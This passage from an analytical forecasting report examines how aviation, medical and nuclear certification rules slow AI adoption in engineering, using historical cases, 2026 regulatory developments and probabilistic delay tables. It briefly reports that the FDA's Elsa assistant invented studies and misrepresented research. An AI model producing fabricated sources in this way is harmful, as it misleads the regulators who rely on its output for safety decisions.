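The design cases suggest that engineers could usually start using a tool well before it replaced any required evidence. Finite element analysis was routine decades before Airbus broke the A380 wing in a load test, and code generators saved programming time before anyone could skip the code review. Computer-aided design had no such delay because it did not replace a required check.

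The operating cases are less direct evidence. Mammogram software became common within about ten years but did not replace radiologists. In the flight engineers' case, adopting the technology is harder to separate from removing the person, because the new technology was a cockpit designed for two pilots.

A forecast that treats "AI adoption" as a single event would not capture this difference. But seven cases are too few to give a reliable average delay, and they do not establish that approval caused the delays.

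### Approval and the rival explanations

Several of the cases hold one factor fairly steady while another changes, which makes them more informative than the dates alone.

The military versions of the first jets flew without a flight engineer, while the civil versions needed a crew of three. This suggests that the weight rule kept a third person in the cockpit for some years, although armed forces may also accept more risk. The rule lasted 17 years, so it caused a delay of at most that long. The actual delay is unknown because nobody knows when a two-pilot jet airliner would first have been safe enough.

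Union resistance explains the next part of the delay. Aloha and United flew the 737 under the same certificate but with different numbers of crew. United kept a third crew member for about 13 years after its first 737 arrived. The union's objections may also have improved safety, and McLucas and colleagues believed that its concerns were genuine. Software tools for engineers have met less organised resistance, and drafters failed to stop computer-aided design.

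Airlines wanted to save the flight engineer's salary, but they generally had to buy a new aircraft to do it. Competition after deregulation in 1978 and rising fuel prices contributed to the retirement of older models, according to the aviation news site NYCAviation. The last twenty years of the flight engineer's decline therefore depended largely on how long older aircraft stayed in service. An engineering firm that adopts an AI tool doesn't have to replace anything so expensive.

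Immature technology is a good explanation for why proof and early mammogram software did not automate more work. By 2018 the software standard had recognised proof for seven years, but Airbus was still building the tools to make it worthwhile. Early mammogram software was approved and paid for, but it did not make radiologists more accurate. Patients would not have benefited if an authority had allowed hospitals to remove the radiologist in 2005.

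Rising demand explains what happened to jobs better than it explains why automation was delayed. More flying, more scans and more onboard software created work for pilots, radiologists and software engineers. But flight engineers disappeared even as air travel grew. Rising demand mostly protected people whose jobs still included tasks the new technology didn't cover.

Approval rules seem to have delayed the removal of human checks more than the use of tools. They were seldom the only cause of delay, and other obstacles often outlasted them. After the FAA accepted two-pilot crews, union opposition and older aircraft still stood in the way, and poor integration between tools still hindered formal proof after DO-178C accepted it. Forecasters will overestimate how much certification slows automation if they blame it for the whole gap between a tool's first use and the end of a human check.

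### Why past cases may mislead

Most earlier tools automated one task. A stress program calculated the stresses in a part, but an engineer still had to choose the loads, write the report, match it to the regulations and answer the authority's questions. Current AI can draft the report and the answers as well as the design, so it can reduce the work that used to accumulate when a tool sped up only one task.

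Automating several tasks at once can raise productivity much more than adding up the gains from earlier single-task tools would suggest. Suppose that approving a part involves five tasks, each taking a fifth of the engineers' time. A tool that does one of them instantly makes the engineers at most 1.25 times as productive. An AI system that does four of them instantly makes them up to five times as productive.

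Formal proof could become easier to use. Airbus struggled with it because engineers had to turn informal designs into formal requirements and help the tool when it couldn't complete a proof. Language models can draft both the requirements and the missing proof steps. An established proof tool can then check the result, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. Someone still has to judge whether the formal requirements correctly describe what the aircraft must do.

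AI could also take longer than earlier tools to replace a check, because language models are harder to qualify under the current tool rules and their suppliers update them often. Airbus could use the same proof tool for years and learn its weaknesses. Frequent updates leave less time to build the kind of record that persuaded the 1981 task force.

The pace of AI progress also makes it hard to predict new delays by scaling old ones. DO-178B came out in 1992 and its successor, DO-178C, in late 2011, about 19 years later. If removing a check requires a new edition of a standard, better AI will not shorten the wait unless the people who write the standard also work faster. If the existing rules already allow the check to be removed, as they did for qualified code generators, the wait could be much shorter than in any of these cases.

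## How to judge whether the approval process itself will speed up

The airliner calculation assumed that physical tests and the authority's review would together take a fixed three years. A forecast for the 2030s should allow that figure to change, because US politicians want faster approvals and regulators have begun to use AI. So far there is little published evidence of time saved. Reviewers' paperwork looks easier to speed up than the physical tests.

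### The proposal to update the airliner standards

The FAA often issues similar exemptions and special conditions to one applicant after another. In June 2026 it proposed writing the most common ones into Part 25, the airliner standards, so that applicants could follow a rule instead of negotiating. The FAA expects this to make certification cheaper and faster without reducing safety (Ryan 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*).

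Most of the proposed changes concern cabin layouts, emergency exit markings, lavatory fire protection, medical stretchers and similar equipment. Others cover propeller and reverse-thrust controls. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), a notice from a US aviation trade association, suggests that members who fit out and modify aircraft may want to review the proposal. A company that installs private-jet interiors could avoid a good deal of negotiation, but the maker of an AI-designed engine bracket would gain very little, because none of these changes affects how it proves the bracket is strong enough.

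The comment period closed on 24 September, and a week later the FAA had not announced a date for a final rule, as Ryan reported. The rewrite of Part 23, the standards for small airplanes, is a rough guide to the timing. An advisory committee began work in 2011, the FAA published a proposal in March 2016 and a final rule that December, and the rule took effect in August 2017. If the Part 25 changes moved from proposal to final rule at the same pace, they would be final in spring 2027.

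The Part 23 rewrite was much more ambitious. It replaced many detailed requirements with statements of the safety result an airplane must achieve. The FAA can accept industry standards as a way to achieve that result, so it can update much of the technical detail without writing a new regulation. On 18 November 2026 it accepted a 2025 edition of one such standard for 65 sections of Part 23, with immediate effect. Ryan (2026) reports that the FAA accepted simplified load calculations for some smaller, slower airplanes (*FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards*). Such a change can reduce the evidence needed for a structural part.

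Airliners are unlikely to get the same treatment soon. GAO's *Electric Aircraft* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a National Academies study's prediction that rewriting the large-airplane standards would be "extremely lengthy and expensive". FAA officials told GAO they had no plans for a complete revision, though they might add result-based rules piece by piece.

New rules also take years to affect finished products. If an aircraft maker applied under new standards in 2028 and certification took the usual five to nine years, the aircraft would be certified between 2033 and 2037.

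### The bill on new kinds of aircraft

Congress is considering a separate bill on advanced air mobility, mainly small electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOLs). Manufacturers want to use them as air taxis. No existing set of US standards fits these aircraft, so the FAA combines parts of several and records the negotiations in documents called issue papers. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes agreeing on the standards as the slow part of the process, because the designer and the FAA go back and forth over large amounts of data.

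A House committee approved the bill, H.R. 7553, on 15 September 2026, and a Senate committee had approved its own version in July. Each version still needed a vote by its full chamber. The FAA would have 180 days after enactment to publish a plan for improving issue papers and using industry standards, and 270 days to publish expected time ranges for major milestones.

According to Ryan (2026), in *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*, the time ranges would not bind the FAA, and the bill has no provisions specific to AI. Inman and colleagues add that the FAA could leave out issues it considers complex, which may well be the ones that cause the longest delays. The bill would probably do more to make approval predictable than to make it fast. That would still help, since FAA officials could not give GAO a specific timeframe for certifying any electric aircraft project.

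### What AI has done for regulators so far

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said on 19 November 2026 that the agency was exploring the use of AI to help certify new kinds of aircraft, including eVTOLs. The AI capability he described as already operational tracks spaceflights, and the FAA had used it to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, according to *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026). A forecaster should therefore treat AI in FAA certification as still only a plan.

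In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which can summarise reports of harm and compare product labels. Marty Makary, then head of the agency, said that one reviewer had cut a task from two or three days to six minutes, according to R&D World. Even if that speedup is typical for the task, the effect on a whole review may be small. If the task took 20 hours of a 200-hour review, doing it instantly would cut the review's hours by 10%.

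Elsa also invented studies and misrepresented research, so reviewers have to check its output. The version the FDA released in May 2026 can search data from more than 40 formerly separate systems. In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) thinks this could shorten reviews but warns that correcting errors could also lengthen them, and gives no data on how review times have changed. According to RAPS, the FDA says it processes public records requests 85% more efficiently with AI, but releasing documents is very different from deciding whether an implant is safe.

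An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has said that AI is cutting months off licensing reviews. The NRC is testing its own generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use a commercial chatbot to find precedents and compare documents. The agency also reports roughly 30% lower resource estimates for one kind of environmental review, but it credits a new planning model, not AI. NRC staff also have a tool for reviewing requests to raise a reactor's power output, with a curated set of documents and prewritten prompts. Nakanishi describes it in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* as "supporting, not replacing, professional judgment".

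The largest figures come from a proposal, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), which puts the possible savings in nuclear reviews at 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. These look like estimates rather than results from completed reviews, since Dave notes that adoption would need commitment from industry and government. European notified bodies may find it hard to produce better numbers because most cannot yet report how long certification takes.

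Applicants' use of AI is easier to measure. In a US Department of Energy demonstration, an AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. A team would normally need four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert judged the chapter to be first-draft quality. If applicants speed up this much and reviewers do not, the authority's queue will grow.

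Even if the authority reviews products much faster, total development time may fall only modestly. The FDA's review of a high-risk device takes 17 months of a 13-year development, so halving the review would shorten development by about 5%.

### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a medical device together with a plan for changing it. This predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and their effect on the device's risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can introduce those changes as planned without a new application. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

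The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 covers AI inside devices. For example, the maker of a program that measures heart scans could retrain it on more scans, as long as its accuracy on a specified test did not fall. But the law applies to devices generally, and the FDA published draft guidance for other devices in August 2024. In principle, the maker of metal plates for broken bones could ask the FDA to accept a range of thicknesses and hole patterns, provided each version passed a bending test. An AI tool could then design new plates within that range.

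Suppose, with invented times, that AI makes the design of each improvement instant, but each one takes four months to approve. Ten improvements, one after another, take 40 months. If the FDA instead takes eight months to approve a plan that covers all ten, and each then needs a month of testing, the total is 18 months. If the plan covers only five and the others need separate applications, the total is 33 months. The gain therefore depends on how many useful changes the maker can foresee, so a plan helps least when an AI tool finds a shape that nobody expected.

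An older arrangement in aviation lets manufacturers approve small design changes themselves. In the United States, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has already accepted, before sending the FAA any data. EASA likewise lets approved design organisations approve minor changes. An AI-designed clip that holds a cable behind a cabin panel might therefore never have to wait for the authority's review.

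### Routes around approval

Some makers can use or sell a product without the usual certificate. Armed forces approve their own aircraft, so an AI-designed part could fly on a military drone years before it flew on an airliner. US launch licences protect the public on the ground, and rockets don't need a type certificate, so SpaceX can change its designs between flights much more freely than Boeing can. Since 2026, makers of light-sport aircraft have also been able to sell larger and faster models by declaring that the aircraft meet industry standards.

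An experimental certificate is more limited and lets a maker test an aircraft but not carry paying passengers. In October 2026 BETA Technologies received the first FAA market survey certificate for an eVTOL (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies*). This kind of experimental certificate lets a maker demonstrate an aircraft to potential buyers and train their crews.

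The FAA also runs a pilot programme for eVTOLs. In July, BETA and a medical company used it to test organ transport from Virginia to Maryland, according to the FAA (2026). But no eVTOL air taxi earned an FAA type certificate in 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Arrangements like this let makers gain experience and publicity early, but their main business still has to wait for certification.

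A maker can also launch first in a country that approves products faster. Medical device companies long favoured Europe for this reason, and many have turned to the United States since the EU's stricter regulation took effect in 2021. An early launch brings in revenue and produces evidence from real use that may help with later applications elsewhere.

### Does China approve aircraft faster?

On 30 September 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that China would beat the United States unless certification became faster, because private investors would not fund new aircraft if approval took a decade. He also blamed difficult certification for the big manufacturers' lack of innovation, according to the German news report *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*.

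Duffy has a point about small electric aircraft. China has fully certified two eVTOLs, EHang's and AutoFlight's, while the FAA has certified none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026). China's regulator took 33 months to certify EHang's, from accepting the application in January 2021 to issuing the type certificate in October 2023. GAO found that the FAA had received 14 eVTOL projects since 2018 but had issued the airworthiness criteria for only two of them by March 2026.

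Some of China's lead, however, may come from certifying a simpler aircraft. EHang's has no wings and carries two passengers on short flights with no pilot on board. The leading American designs carry a pilot and up to four passengers, and have to switch between hovering and flying on their wings. The FAA also lost time in 2022 when it changed the certification path for eVTOLs, a delay unrelated to the aircraft themselves.

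For airliners, the Chinese record does not support Duffy. The state-owned manufacturer COMAC applied in 2010 for a certificate for its C919, a competitor to Boeing's 737. The C919 first flew in 2017, and China's regulator certified it in September 2022. Although the Chinese state badly wanted the aircraft, approval took almost 12 years from application, compared with about eight for Boeing's 787 and five for the 737 MAX 8 and 9. COMAC was building its first airliner of this size, so inexperience probably explains much of the difference.

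A Chinese certificate also has limited value abroad. The FAA allows Chinese eVTOLs only experimental flights in the United States, and the head of EASA said in 2025 that European approval of the C919 would take another three to six years. Forecasters should therefore give China considerable weight when estimating when an AI-designed aircraft will first carry passengers anywhere, but much less when estimating when one will do so for an American or European airline.

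### What could slow approval down

Accidents can reverse a reform. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a stricter certification law in December 2020. The FAA did not publish *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a proposal to carry out some of the law's requirements, until 2024. But an authority can tighten its practice much faster than it can change its regulations. After a panel blew off a MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA increased its supervision of Boeing within weeks. If an AI-designed part caused a crash, the FAA could start asking for more evidence on similar parts long before anyone wrote a new rule.

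Political pressure does not always override caution. On the day Duffy called for faster certification, the FAA was withholding approval of the 737 MAX 10 because of a software problem, though it certified the aircraft in October.

Staff shortages matter most for new technology. Four of the seven manufacturers GAO interviewed said the FAA had too few experts in electric propulsion. In July 2025, two of its certification branches needed a total of eight more such employees. The FAA said in March 2026 that shortages were no longer delaying electric projects, but staff in those branches warned that they might not be able to handle more applications. Only 23 of the 16,788 certification projects the FAA had received since 2018 were for electric propulsion, so a few unusual designs were enough to strain the specialists.

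The FAA could delegate more findings to manufacturers, but it says it cannot safely do this for electric propulsion until it has more experience. It may well be as cautious about unfamiliar AI-generated structures. Bedford said in May 2026 that the agency had put significant resources into its certification team, mainly to prepare for eVTOLs, according to CAPA's *US FAA administrator* (2026). By contrast, the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, though it later rehired some of them.

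Mutual recognition usually saves time, because one authority can accept much of another's work. It also discourages any one country from relaxing its rules alone. If the FAA dropped a test that EASA still required, a manufacturer that wanted to sell in Europe would have to run it anyway. The June 2026 proposal avoids this problem by bringing several US rules closer to European ones. That month the two agencies also agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of their work on new aircraft. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the reviews will cover certification pathways and data-sharing.

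### How to test each step

A forecaster can judge whether a step will get faster by asking what sets its length (physics, law, agency practice or staffing) and then how long a similar change took in the past. A step often has more than one constraint, and removing one saves no time if another still sets the step's length.

Boeing's flight tests of the MAX 10, for example, took more than 2,060 hours. At four hours a day, that would take one aircraft 515 days and four aircraft about 129. Physics limits how quickly an aircraft can complete a test, but the authority influences how many hours of testing are necessary, and the maker's budget determines how many aircraft share them.

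Fatigue tests also show why the distinction matters, because the certificate can come sooner even if the test takes just as long. A full-size airliner structure may need years in a test rig to simulate a lifetime of flights. But US rules let the FAA issue the type certificate before the test ends, if the agency has approved a plan for finishing it. Until the test is finished, no aircraft may fly more than half the number of cycles that the test structure has completed.

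The table applies these questions to the aircraft sequence.

| Step | What mainly sets its length | How long a comparable change took |
|---|---|---|
| Agree which rules apply | Law for familiar features, agency practice for new ones | Part 23 rewrite: about six years. Guidance for eVTOLs: three years after the FAA changed their certification path |
| Agree how to show compliance | Agency practice | Simulated seat crash tests: 15 years from permission to detailed guidance. |
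| Run ground and flight tests | Physics, the number of tests required and the maker's budget | Stress analysis was routine by the 1980s, but large strength tests continued |
| Review the evidence and make findings | Staffing and agency practice | England's Building Safety Regulator: median approval time nearly halved within a year of a new unit taking over |
| Issue the certificate | Law, which reserves the decision for the FAA, and staffing | The MAX 10's came two to three months after its last test flight, so there is little left to save |

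The review is probably the step that can speed up soonest, because an authority can hire people, reorganise or give its reviewers AI tools without waiting for a new regulation. Budget cuts or a rush of applications could quickly undo the gain. Replacing tests with simulation could save more time, but the manufacturer would first need test results to validate the simulation.

In the hypothetical airliner programme, AI cut the total time from eight years to 3.5, of which two years are tests and one is review. The table below shows what happens if the approval process improves as well.

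| Change to the approval process | Programme length | Speed-up over the original eight years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 2.3 times |
| Review takes half as long | 3 years | 2.7 times |
| Tests take half as long | 2.5 years | 3.2 times |
| Both take half as long | 2 years | 4 times |

For a maker that applies in 2027, halving the review time is optimistic but possible, because hiring and AI tools could take effect before the compliance documents arrive. Halving the tests in time for the same aircraft would require the FAA and the maker to agree on new methods much faster than they did for aircraft seats. A forecaster could reasonably use 2.3-fold as the central case for that aircraft, 2.7-fold as the fast case, and 4-fold only for programmes that start well into the 2030s.

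## How to build certification into a forecast of AI adoption

A forecast of how fast AI will take over hardware engineering as a whole needs more than the range for one airliner programme, because most engineers don't design airliners. It has to combine estimates for products with very different approval steps, and it needs a date for when AI can do the design work. Forecasters disagree sharply about that date and about how much regulation will matter afterwards.

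### The dispute over "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because someone has to turn each new AI method into a usable product and organisations then have to change how they work. Where mistakes have serious consequences, Narayanan and Kapoor see "extremely strong safety-related speed limits", which regulators such as the FDA often enforce. They predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in such work.

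The best argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is that safety limits can slow learning from experience. Developers of self-driving cars needed real driving to improve the software, but safety limited how much driving each version could do, so the process took more than two decades. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in hours.

The argument applies only partly to hardware design. An AI tool can train on millions of simulated brackets without hurting anyone. But if a new kind of structure cracks only after 15 years in service, there will be no data on that failure to learn from until then, however good the AI is.

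In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Its evidence is that professionals adopted chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

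Both figures count people who use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that such counts can mislead, since 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Still, the reply is probably right about engineers' daily work. An engineer can ask a chatbot to check a stress calculation without anyone's permission, just as a doctor can ask about a treatment plan.

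The argument about aggressive users is much weaker for the finished product. An aircraft maker that adopts AI faster than its rivals still can't deliver an airliner without a type certificate. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, though it expects AI to help overcome them, partly by helping to cut red tape.

### How the two sides have moved in 2026

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan again listed the need to "navigate regulation" among the reasons AI affects jobs slowly. Two months later, in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, Narayanan does not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work.

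The AI Futures Project thinks such a discontinuity is close. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That work includes an engineer's calculations and compliance documents, but not physical fatigue tests or test flights.

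On the same day, Kapoor, Narayanan and a co-author announced a research organisation to study what limits AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. They also criticise people who point to slow clinical trials and stop there. They treat finding the bottleneck as only the "starting point" and then ask whether testing can become faster.

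The two sides therefore disagree less about certification than their titles suggest. Neither treats today's approval times as permanent, and even a critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. They disagree mainly about how soon AI will far exceed human experts and how much of the remaining delay it could then remove.

### Whether the sepsis tool needed approval

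Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is a tool that warns doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It was built by the electronic health records company Epic Systems and looked accurate in the company's own validation, but it missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

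Epic's sepsis tool needed no FDA review, and 170 hospitals and other providers had introduced it since 2017, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Researchers at the University of Michigan then found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases at their own hospital and raised false alarms for thousands of other patients. Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the tool to their patients and had defined sepsis differently. *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*, from the American Council on Science and Health, quotes researchers who attribute the use of such algorithms in hundreds of hospitals to easy installation and "loose federal regulations".

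The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that ordinary testing can miss serious errors in complex models. But hospitals adopted this tool quickly and without approval, so a forecaster should count it as an example of fast adoption, not of regulation slowing adoption down.

An approved alternative came much later. epocrates' *FDA clears first AI tool to flag sepsis before clinicians can* (May 2026) reported that the new tool had reduced deaths in hospitals that used it. FDA clearance also lets hospitals bill public insurance for the tool. Approval can therefore speed up later adoption, which forecasts of regulatory delay usually leave out.

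### Regulation in models of economic growth

Economists' standard way to represent work that machines can't yet do is to model the economy as producing goods by combining many tasks, where doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another. For example, a factory can't make up for a missing safety test by producing extra drawings. Aghion, Jones and Jones use this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which treats AI as the latest form of an automation process at least 200 years old.

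In the extreme case, every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and workers can move freely between tasks. Amdahl's law then applies to the whole economy as it does to a single project. If AI took over 90% of the work, output per worker could rise at most tenfold. Workers would then spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so the tasks that are hardest to automate matter more as automation advances.

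The model has no separate term for regulation. A modeller can treat a required human check as a task that AI cannot do, but that leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. If approval delays every new airliner by nine years, the benefits arrive nine years later but can eventually grow at the same rate. If the approval queue keeps getting longer, the benefits would grow more slowly.

How much a fixed approval time matters depends on how fast the economy grows. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because AI will affect the economy with "long and variable lags". They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5% a year, the economy grows by about half during a nine-year approval. At 10% it more than doubles,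 and if it doubled every year it would reach 512 times its original size. Faster growth would probably create much stronger pressure to shorten approvals.

### Scenarios in which the rules disappear

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes an economy of that last kind. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI plans production "and red tape is waived". By the end of that year the zones produce a million new robots a month. On its own, the zone economy would double in about a year.

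In the scenario, a military race leads governments to waive the rules, but the scenario does not estimate how likely they are to do so. Outside the zones, new medicines move through the FDA at record speed but still excruciatingly slowly, even though AI is by then far beyond the best humans in every field. So even a scenario with very fast AI progress includes a long approval delay for some products.

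Product certification may also do little to slow such a boom, because factories would mostly be building production machines for their own use, and those seldom need an outside body's approval. Permits for land, power and pollution would probably delay them more. The zones could grow without any change to the rules on selling airliners to the public.

Some fast scenarios don't rely on a waiver. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview about research on an AI-driven industrial explosion, reports roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The estimate uses tables of what industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. Such tables would include a test laboratory's fees, but not the years a design spends waiting for approval. The estimate is therefore better evidence about factories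 building more factories than about new types of aircraft.

A forecaster who borrows a growth rate from one of these scenarios should check which rules that scenario assumes. Adding the full FAA delay to a scenario that already waives it would be inconsistent, as would applying a waiver for robot factories to passenger aircraft.

### Choosing what to forecast and dividing up the engineers

In a paper on AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the wide range of forecasts to several unknowns, including the speed of AI progress, the pace of diffusion and how well AI can substitute for workers. Estimating each one separately makes it easier to see why two forecasts differ and to update one part when new evidence arrives.

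The forecaster first needs a quantity that someone could later check. One option is the year in which AI has done at least 80% of the design tasks for most new products that reach users. A forecast of engineering jobs would need to measure hours of work instead, and would give earlier dates.

The next step is to divide engineers by the kind of approval their products need. In an example with invented shares, 60% work on products that the maker can approve itself, 25% on buildings and similar structures that need a licensed engineer's seal and a permit, and 15% on new aircraft and other products that need an authority's type approval.

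Real shares are hard to find. US statistics list roughly 70,000 aerospace engineers and 300,000 mechanical engineers, but don't include a count of the mechanical engineers who design aircraft parts. Job titles also don't separate work that needs approval from work that doesn't. If engineers in the 15% group spent half their hours on fixtures and test rigs, only 7.5% of engineering would face the longest delay.

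### When AI can do the work

The forecaster then estimates when AI will be able to do the design work for each group if engineers check the results. The Remote Labor Index measures general progress by testing AI on real freelance projects, including computer-aided design and architecture. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

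At that pace the index may soon stop being informative. It also covers work that needs no certification, such as video and graphic design, and a client may accept work that a certification authority would reject. The index is better evidence that AI can produce the drawings than that it can produce the compliance evidence.

Even specialists in AI forecasting get these dates wrong. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, that much speed-up had a less than 4% chance in their most aggressive model. Forecasters should therefore use several dates instead of one.

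The illustration uses a 30% chance that AI can do the design work by 2028, a 40% chance that it reaches that point in 2030 and a 30% chance that it takes until 2035. The 2028 figure comes from giving 60% weight to the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range and 40% weight to no chance by 2028. Readers who trust them more, or less, can change it.

### Three products and their delays

For each group, the delay runs from when AI can do the design work to when most new products reaching users have AI-made designs. Part of that delay would exist without regulation, so it helps to estimate that part separately from the part regulation adds.

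For a typical consumer device such as a coffee machine, approval requires some work but adds almost no calendar time. The maker needs about a year to test the design, prepare the factory and start selling. In the EU, the maker then signs its own declaration that the machine meets the rules. In the United States, an unlicensed employee can design the machine under the industrial exemption. If the machine has Wi-Fi, the radio needs certification, but makers often avoid most of that work by buying a pre-certified module. The maker can still be sued if the machine causes a fire.

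The steel frame of an office building takes longer. Engineering firms might need a year to test AI tools and arrange insurance, and construction might take two. A licensed engineer also has to check and seal the plans, and the local authority has to issue a permit, which together might add another year at first. The seal probably matters more to a forecast of engineer hours than to a forecast of the opening date, because even a firm that gets its permit in a month still has to pay an engineer to check the plans.

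The delay for an airliner part depends on whether it is for an existing design or a new one. GE's bracket for an existing engine went from design to production in under ten months, so a similar AI-designed part could be in service about a year after the tools are ready. A bracket for an entirely new airliner can't enter service until the aircraft does.

Suppose a manufacturer launches a programme that relies on AI after 3.5 years, spends two years agreeing with the authority on how to prove the unusual structure safe, and then takes another 3.5 years to complete the programme, as in the earlier example. The total is nine years. Without certification, it would be five, including about a year of tests that the manufacturer would still want to do.

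| Group | Share of engineers | Delay without an approval step | Added by the approval step | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices and similar | 60% | 1 year | 0 | 1 year |
| Building structures | 25% | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| New airliners and similar | 15% | 5 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Average | | 2.1 years | 0.85 years | 2.95 years |

The average delay is about three years, but the median engineer's delay is one year. The airliner group makes up 15% of engineers and contributes almost half of the average. The average is the right figure for estimating the total benefit lost to delay, and the median for estimating when most engineers' products will have changed.

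On these numbers, certification adds about ten months to the average delay and nothing to the median, but four years to the delay for a new airliner. Saying that "regulation delays AI by three years" would be wrong for every group, and would mean treating construction time and factory preparation as regulation.

### Allowing for rule changes and combining the estimates

Certification delays may change before the products are ready. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI can go from an amusing toy to a datacentre full of geniuses in the several years that Congress may take to act. He was writing about AI laws, but a change to aviation law could take as long. Agencies can reorganise their reviews without a new law, so some delays could shorten sooner.

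Suppose the forecaster gives a 25% chance that approval becomes faster, 60% that it stays about the same and 15% that it becomes slower, for example after an accident. In these three cases, the total delay is six, nine and twelve years for a new airliner, and three, four and six years for a building. The delay for the consumer device is one year in all three.

Three capability dates and three delays give nine possible outcomes for the airliner. If the date and the delay are independent, the probability of each outcome is the product of their probabilities. For example, if AI is ready in 2030 (40%) and the delay is nine years (60%), the outcome is 2039, with a probability of 24%. Sorting the outcomes by date gives the range.

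| Group | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 | 70% |
| Building structures | 2032 | 2034 | 2039 | 64% |
| New airliners | 2036 | 2039 | 2044 | 8% |

The expected share of engineers working in groups that have switched is 59% by 2035 and 93% by 2040. The inputs are invented, so the method and the effect of each input on the result are more useful than the figures themselves. The capability date matters most for consumer devices. For airliners, the delay shifts the whole range by almost a decade.

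It is doubtful that the speed of approval is independent of when AI is ready. If very capable AI arrives early, it might also help regulators and manufacturers shorten approval, as the AI Futures Project expects. In the extreme case, the entire 25% chance of faster approval would fall in scenarios where AI is ready by 2028, and the chance that new airliners switch by 2035 would rise from 8% to 25%. Early AI could also slow approval by flooding the authority with applications. A forecaster who expects either effect should adjust the probabilities to reflect it instead of just quoting a wider range.

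### When one sector stands for all engineering

A forecaster who knows aviation well might apply its delay to all engineers. With the inputs above, that would lower the expected share of engineers in groups that have switched by 2035 from 59% to 8%. Applying the consumer-device delay to all engineers would give 70%, which is close to 59%, but the forecaster would miss that new airliners have hardly changed. The error is also larger in a forecast for a particular industry.

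Both sides of the "normal technology" dispute run this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor draw heavily on hospitals and criminal justice, where AI makes or guides decisions about individual people. The AI Futures Project relies on programmers, lawyers and doctors, who can try a chatbot at their desks. Neither set of examples is much like the case of a pump designer, whose employer can test the product on a rig and then sell it on its own declaration of conformity.

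Forecasters can also misjudge a sector by looking at its most famous product. The 737 MAX 7 took years and GE's bracket took months, though both came under the same authority. A forecaster with time for only a few cases would learn more from one ordinary product in each group than from three famous aircraft.

### Signs that should move the forecast

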